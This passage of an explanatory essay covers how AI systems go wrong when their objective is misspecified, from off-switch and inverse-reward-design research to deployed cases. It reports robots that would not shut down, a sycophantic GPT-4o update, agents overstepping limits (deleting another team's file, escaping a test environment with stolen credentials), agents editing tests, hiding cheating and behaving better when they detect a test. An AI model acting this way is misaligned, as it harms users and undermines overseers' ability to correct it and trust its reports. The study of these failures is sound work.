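Extra features give the robot more ways to explain an order, and therefore more reason to follow it, as the three tray routes show. Suppose the robot records minutes but not damage, and the household orders route B. B takes 6 minutes, between C's 2 and A's 10, so no weight on time, positive or negative, puts it first. The robot can't explain the order and takes another route. If the household orders A instead, the robot can explain the order only by concluding that the household likes slow deliveries. If the robot records damage too, some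 weights on damage put B first, so it can explain an order for B.

A robot that picks the feature weights that best explain a single order should almost always agree with that order, as long as some weights could justify it. Milli and colleagues use this to detect when features are missing from the robot's model. They had the robot obey its first ten orders and check, for each one separately, whether it would have chosen the same action after seeing only that order. If it disagreed too often, it kept obeying indefinitely. This robot did better than one without the trial period when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

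### Errors that no order can correct

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that these guarantees fail in the situations people want an off switch for. The off-switch game is based on CIRL, or *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a general framework in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward but only the person knows what it is.

In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and each is equally likely, so the risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead. It then scores the risky plan at 2 or 54, both higher than its scores for the safe plan (1) and for shutting down (0). This robot can learn the value of θ from the person's orders, but it would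 not shut down at either value.

In 5% of cases the robot has the sign error and θ is 1, so it causes a loss of 50. That lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the robot can ever earn when it works properly. Adding an off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't change the result. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe plan and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. This earns an average of 0.9, because the result is 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest.

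Hard-coding fails if the robot can find a way to its goal that avoids the switch. Carey tries two fixes. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly, so the robot is useless. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have earned makes it nearly indifferent to being shut down, but then it avoids the switch for a trivial gain, such as reusing the switch's parts.

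Carey also describes a fault that the trial period would miss. If the robot's model treats a good action and a bad action as the same, and the robot always performs the bad one, it still predicts every order perfectly during the trial. Afterwards it performs the bad action forever, and if the good action was shutting down, it never shuts down. The robot that couldn't distinguish a gouged floor from a smooth one had the same kind of fault.

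Whether a robot should disobey a person depends on which of them is more likely to be wrong. Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to decide for themselves when to obey, but to err towards obedience until their models of human preferences improve. Carey wants the off switch to work even after everything else has failed, and would run it through a small module that engineers can verify separately and that the robot has no incentive to remove.

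Raising the stakes in the shortcut example favours Carey's position. Suppose a bad shortcut loses 100 instead of 10, and the judge still errs a tenth of the time. A robot that is 99% sure expects 8.9 from acting and 8.81 from waiting, so it overrides the judge. If its confidence is justified, forcing it to wait loses 0.09. If the real chance of a good outcome is 60%, acting is worth −34 and waiting is worth 1.4, so forcing it to wait gains 35.4. Designers should therefore impose the wait if more than about one robot in 400 is overconfident in this way. The robot can't be left to make that calculation, because its model leaves out the possibility that its confidence is misplaced. The toddler is still a problem for a hard-coded switch, but designers can address that by choosing who can press it.

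### Treating the written objective as evidence

People often write an objective down instead of giving orders, and a robot can treat that as a guess too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers write a reward because it worked well in the environments they had in mind:

P(written reward, given the true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward it earns in the training environment)

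Here a larger β means a more skilful designer. The robot infers a probability distribution over true rewards from the written reward. Any two true rewards that would have led to the same behaviour in training fit the written reward equally well.

Suppose the tray robot's designers tested it in a padded building where nothing could break, and wrote an objective that counted only minutes. The robot would have behaved the same way there whatever weight the objective gave to damage, so the missing weight is no evidence that the household doesn't care about damage. Suppose the robot therefore treats all weights from 0 to 6 as equally likely when it moves to the building with routes A, B and C.

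| How the robot reads the objective | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Route taken | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literally, with a weight of 0 | −10 | −6 | −2 | C | −22 |
| Averaging over the weights | −10 | −9 | −14 | B | −11 |
| Assuming the worst weight | −10 | −12 | −26 | A | −10 |

Averaging gives the same choice as a fixed weight of 3, so the robot's uncertainty has no effect on its plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot, which used inverse reward design, plan for the worst case. It crossed a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target, and the test maps also contained lava, which the designer had forgotten. In the hardest version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. It still avoided lava far better than a robot that took the written reward literally. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every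 square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. Inference became harder for the robot using inverse reward design, because the behaviour it had to explain now depended on the classifier's labels instead of directly on the measurements.

Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including things people would like. The researchers' example is a giant pot of gold, and they suggest the robot ask the designer about such cases. The method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the candidates can differ from the rewards a designer might write, so a robot can consider a damage penalty that nobody wrote down. A robot whose candidates cover only minutes still takes route C. The method misleads the robot if the designer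 was wrong about what would happen in training, like the supervisor who mixed up two switches.

### Asking whether any hypothesis fits

A robot that is uncertain among several hypotheses normally estimates which one is right. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a robot arm also estimates whether any of them is right. In the paper's example, a person pushes away an arm carrying a cup because it is too close to their body. The arm has no feature for distance from people. The push also happens to bring the cup nearer the table, so an ordinary learning method infers that the person wants the cup low.

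Their test is whether the person could have produced the same change more easily. Someone who wanted the cup lower would have pushed straight down, so a mostly sideways push was probably about something else. The arm's confidence that the push concerned a feature it knows is

*k* ÷ (2 × (effort of the actual push − effort of the easiest push with the same effect))

where effort is the squared size of the push and *k* is the number of dimensions it can have, which is 7 for this arm. If the actual push took 10 units and the easiest one would have taken 9, the confidence is 3.5. If the easiest one would have taken 1, it is about 0.4. The arm converts this number into a probability that the push was relevant, learns fully from pushes that surely were, and ignores those that surely weren't.

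Twelve people tried both methods on four tasks with a real arm. In two of the tasks, they had to correct something for which the arm had no feature, and the cautious method had significantly lower regret. Participants also reported less unintended learning overall with that method. The methods did equally well in the other two tasks, so the caution had no measurable disadvantage there. But the sample was small, and ten of the twelve had technical backgrounds. The arm also didn't learn what the person wanted, so although it avoided drawing a false conclusion about the table, it would have kept carrying cups too close to people.

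In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations of a task. They acknowledge that a robot with a richer set of hypotheses can explain almost any single input fairly well and will attribute the rest to human clumsiness. It would need many varied inputs to detect that no single hypothesis explains them all. This complicates Milli and colleagues' advice to err on the side of extra features. Extra features make it less likely that the robot's model is missing something, but they also make it harder for the robot to detect when something is missing.

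### When the correction comes too late

A robot could also avoid committing itself until it knows more. Turner studied *proportional regret*, the share of the attainable value that a policy loses, and found that if a robot never learns about the true reward, any policy it follows will lose at least half of that value in the worst case.

Suppose a robot has to go through one of two doors, and both then lock permanently. The true reward is 1 behind one door and 0 behind the other, and the robot has no idea which. If it tosses a coin, it gets half the attainable value on average. Any other rule does worse if the reward is behind the door it favours less. With ten doors, the best guarantee is a tenth. According to Turner, telling the robot the true reward later often helps little. In this example, it doesn't help at all once the doors have locked. Periodically revising a proxy has the same weakness.

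Turner's method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises an action for changing how well the robot could pursue a set of other goals:

reward − λ × average size of the change in attainable value across the other goals, compared with doing nothing

If an action lowers the attainable value of one goal from 10 to 4 and leaves a second unchanged, the penalty is based on the average change, which is 3. Randomly generated goals were enough to produce cautious but effective behaviour in grid worlds, even though they contained no information about the true reward. A robot that can still pursue many arbitrary goals can probably still pursue the right one once somebody specifies it. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so it should also discourage a robot from disabling its off switch. But it only protects things that affect how well the robot could achieve the other goals,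 so it can't protect a floor whose condition the robot doesn't record.

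## What deployed systems show about the size of the harm

Most of the losses measured so far come from games, simulations and test problems, where researchers could calculate the true reward or choose a stand-in for it. For systems in public use, researchers have to rely on observable evidence, such as users' stated preferences, their complaints, or how often a model breaks the rules of a task.

### What Twitter selected and what its users wanted

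Twitter (now X) allowed a nearly direct measurement because it offered both a ranked feed and a plain one. The ranked feed ordered tweets by predicted engagement, such as retweets, replies, or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The plain feed showed the newest tweets from the accounts a user followed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two for 806 American users in February 2023.

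A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked feed, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets for the plain feed. Participants then saw all the tweets mixed together in random order. For each one, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, what emotions its author expressed and how it made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also said how it affected their view of each political side.

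| Outcome | Ranked feed minus plain feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger (all tweets) | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger (political tweets) | +0.75 |
| Author is hostile to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents | −0.17 |
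| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |

Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small. If we treat the users' answers as the true reward and the plain feed as the baseline without the optimiser, ranking brought a tiny net gain overall and a small net loss on political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. Someone who looked only at time spent, or only at the average over all tweets, would have missed the loss.

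This harm is much milder than in the recommender model, where optimisation drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. One likely reason is that a feed can show only tweets that people have written, and people often engage with tweets they like.

The users' answers are an imperfect measure of what is good for them. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the ranked feed, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side, but about as much towards the other side. Anyone who thinks people should hear from their political opponents would consider part of that change harmful.

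The audit may understate the effect of ranking, because ranking also influences whom people follow and what they write, and both of these shape the plain feed. But the feelings the audit recorded may not last. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted two weeks to three months found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political groups. The audit's participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

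The audit compares one strength of optimisation with none, which is its main limitation as evidence of how harm varies with the gap. It can't show whether a feed tuned twice as hard for engagement would do twice as much harm, ten times as much or hardly any more.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, changed the proxy itself. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, and an update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

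Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy* (trying to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice). The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless can combine in this way. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 and a flattering one 0, while user feedback scores the frank answer 0 and the flattering one 2. One change gives feedback a weight of 0.2 and leaves 0.8 on the main signal, so the frank answer wins by 0.8 to 0.4. A second change adds another 0.2 to the weight on feedback and leaves 0.6 on the main signal, so the flattering answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6. Either change alone would have passed a test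 of which answer the model prefers.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because of positive signals from users. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

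The trial with users was a weak check because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. The expert testers were judging something else, so their unease, though vague, was better evidence than it seemed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

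People could correct this error within days, which limited the harm. The case shows that a change its makers expected to be fairly subtle can produce plainly bad behaviour. But OpenAI published neither the weights on its reward signals nor any estimate of the harm to users, so the case can't be used to measure how the harm grew with the error.

### User reports of misbehaving agents

AI agents edit files and run commands, so they can do more direct damage than chatbots. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, sorted by severity.

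| Severity | Meaning | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | no real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor | recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Significant | real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe | irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | rating missing or unreadable | 27 | 0.7% |

The project collects posts from GitHub (a site where programmers share code and report faults), the forums Hacker News and LessWrong, and X. A language model assigns each report to one or more of fourteen categories. The published figures include only reports labelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. They leave out posts from X and records from another incident database because of rules on republishing them. Nobody has verified that the incidents happened as described.

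The 3.4% is a share of complaints, not of uses. If the 121 severe reports came from a million agent sessions, severe harm would occur about once in 8,000 sessions; if they came from a billion, about once in 8 million. The collection has no count of sessions, so the rate per session can't be calculated from it.

The reported mix of minor and severe failures may also be misleading. Many people won't bother to post about a trivial fault, and a company that loses a database may prefer to keep quiet. If an agent hides its failure well enough, as the tray robot hides the broken cups, no one will report it.

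The reports are also hard to connect to any particular gap. The classifier labelled only 6.0% of them as reward hacking. The largest category, at 43.4%, was *overeagerness*, where an agent does more than the user wanted. This could come from a preference missing from the training reward or from an unclear request. An accompanying essay with the same title counts overeagerness as part of the reward-hacking family, on the grounds that training rewarded finishing the task more than respecting safeguards. This explanation is plausible, but a user's complaint isn't enough to confirm it.

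The essay puts the worst losses at thousands of dollars and argues that they are this small only because people still give agents small jobs. If so, losses would grow as people delegate larger jobs, even if the models stayed the same.

A sample of ordinary sessions gives a better idea of frequency than a collection of complaints. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, describes such a sample, in which the research group Transluce searched transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce found high rates of both, and in nearly 2% of the transcripts the behaviour was flagrant or highly consequential. That figure is a rate of misbehaviour and doesn't measure the harm that resulted.

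### How often current models cheat in tests

The safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models on the same tasks with the same permissions, on 1 December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Gray Swan tested agents in scenarios across 11 environments and repeated each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, one agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

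| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
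| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest scores. The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the lowest few scores means little, but the difference between 4% and 50% is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

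Other tests of the same models give different rates. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30% on a benchmark still in development. Gray Swan scored both at 4.1%. Results for earlier models also varied greatly between tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* covers 13 models and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model from the same developer, tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a coding test, according to Rogero. A cheating rate therefore describes a model on a particular set of tasks, and nobody knows which set best resembles ordinary use.

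A model may also behave better because it can tell it is being tested. peralice took an environment in which Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one sentence to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a low cheating rate in a test is weaker evidence about how a model behaves in deployment for a recent model than for an older one.

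### Does capability make the harm larger or the gap smaller?

Russell's argument implies that a more capable model does more harm for the same gap. An attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, fits this well. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents broke out of the test environment and used stolen credentials to reach the test's solutions on Hugging Face's servers, instead of working on the problems. A year earlier, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that edited the tests or the scoring code to get a better score. In both years the models pursued a score when people wanted honest work. Editing a test file mostly wastes the time of whoever ran the test, but the later agents had the skill to harm an outside company. Capability wasn't the only difference, because OpenAI had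 also weakened the models' usual refusals for the July test.

More hopefully, better training may narrow the gap as models improve. The fall from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 supports this, because the developer and the test stayed the same. OpenAI's models also seem to have improved. Rogero recounts that in June 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model on a set of software tasks that METR uses. Five months later, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1% on Gray Swan's test, though the two tests differ too much to compare the results.

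Results differ across studies on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two in which they generally did, with OpenAI's GPT models as the exception in one and Claude models in the other. In a third, more capable models cheated less. Rogero also describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which the model o3 increasingly favoured the grader over human instructions as training went on. This is evidence about longer training against a flawed grader rather than about capability, but developers often increase both together.

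Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives a reason to doubt that training has solved the problem. It attributes the problem to poor training rewards on tasks whose results are hard to check, and argues that efforts to train a good character haven't overcome the effect of those rewards. The newest models came out after that essay, and their low scores count somewhat against it. But a benchmark can only use tasks where someone can tell whether the agent cheated, so good results are least informative about the hard-to-check tasks that worry Redwood most.

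The two possibilities are compatible, because expected harm depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how much damage each case does. Suppose a new model cheats in 4.1% of runs instead of 14.1%, but each case does four times the damage because the model handles more important work. Expected harm per run rises by about 16%, because 4.1 × 4 = 16.4, compared with 14.1 before. If each case does only three times the damage, expected harm falls by about 13%. Cheating tests measure how often models misbehave, and incident reports give some indication of the damage, but none of these sources measures both for the same model.

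The evidence seems to favour the hopeful view for routine cheating by the best models, and Russell's view for the rare cases where an agent uses advanced skills to get round a barrier. It doesn't show whether a gap of a given size is causing more total harm over time, because three other things have changed along with capability.

The first is *use*. If people run ten times as many agents, they will see about ten times as many incidents and make more complaints, even if the models are no worse and the gap hasn't changed.

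Permissions have changed too. A mistaken command may wipe a disk if the agent can run it, but an agent that can only suggest commands can't delete anything unless its user agrees. To separate the effect of permissions from that of capability, researchers would have to give old and new models the same access on the same jobs and compare the total damage.

*Detection* affects how much of the harm anyone sees. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts under ordinary instructions. Of two earlier audits of cybersecurity tests, one found cheating in 0.3% of logs and the other in 3.4% of successful attempts. The audits covered different models and counted different things, so closer inspection explains only part of the increase. Asking models whether they cheated is not a reliable substitute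 for inspecting their work. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.
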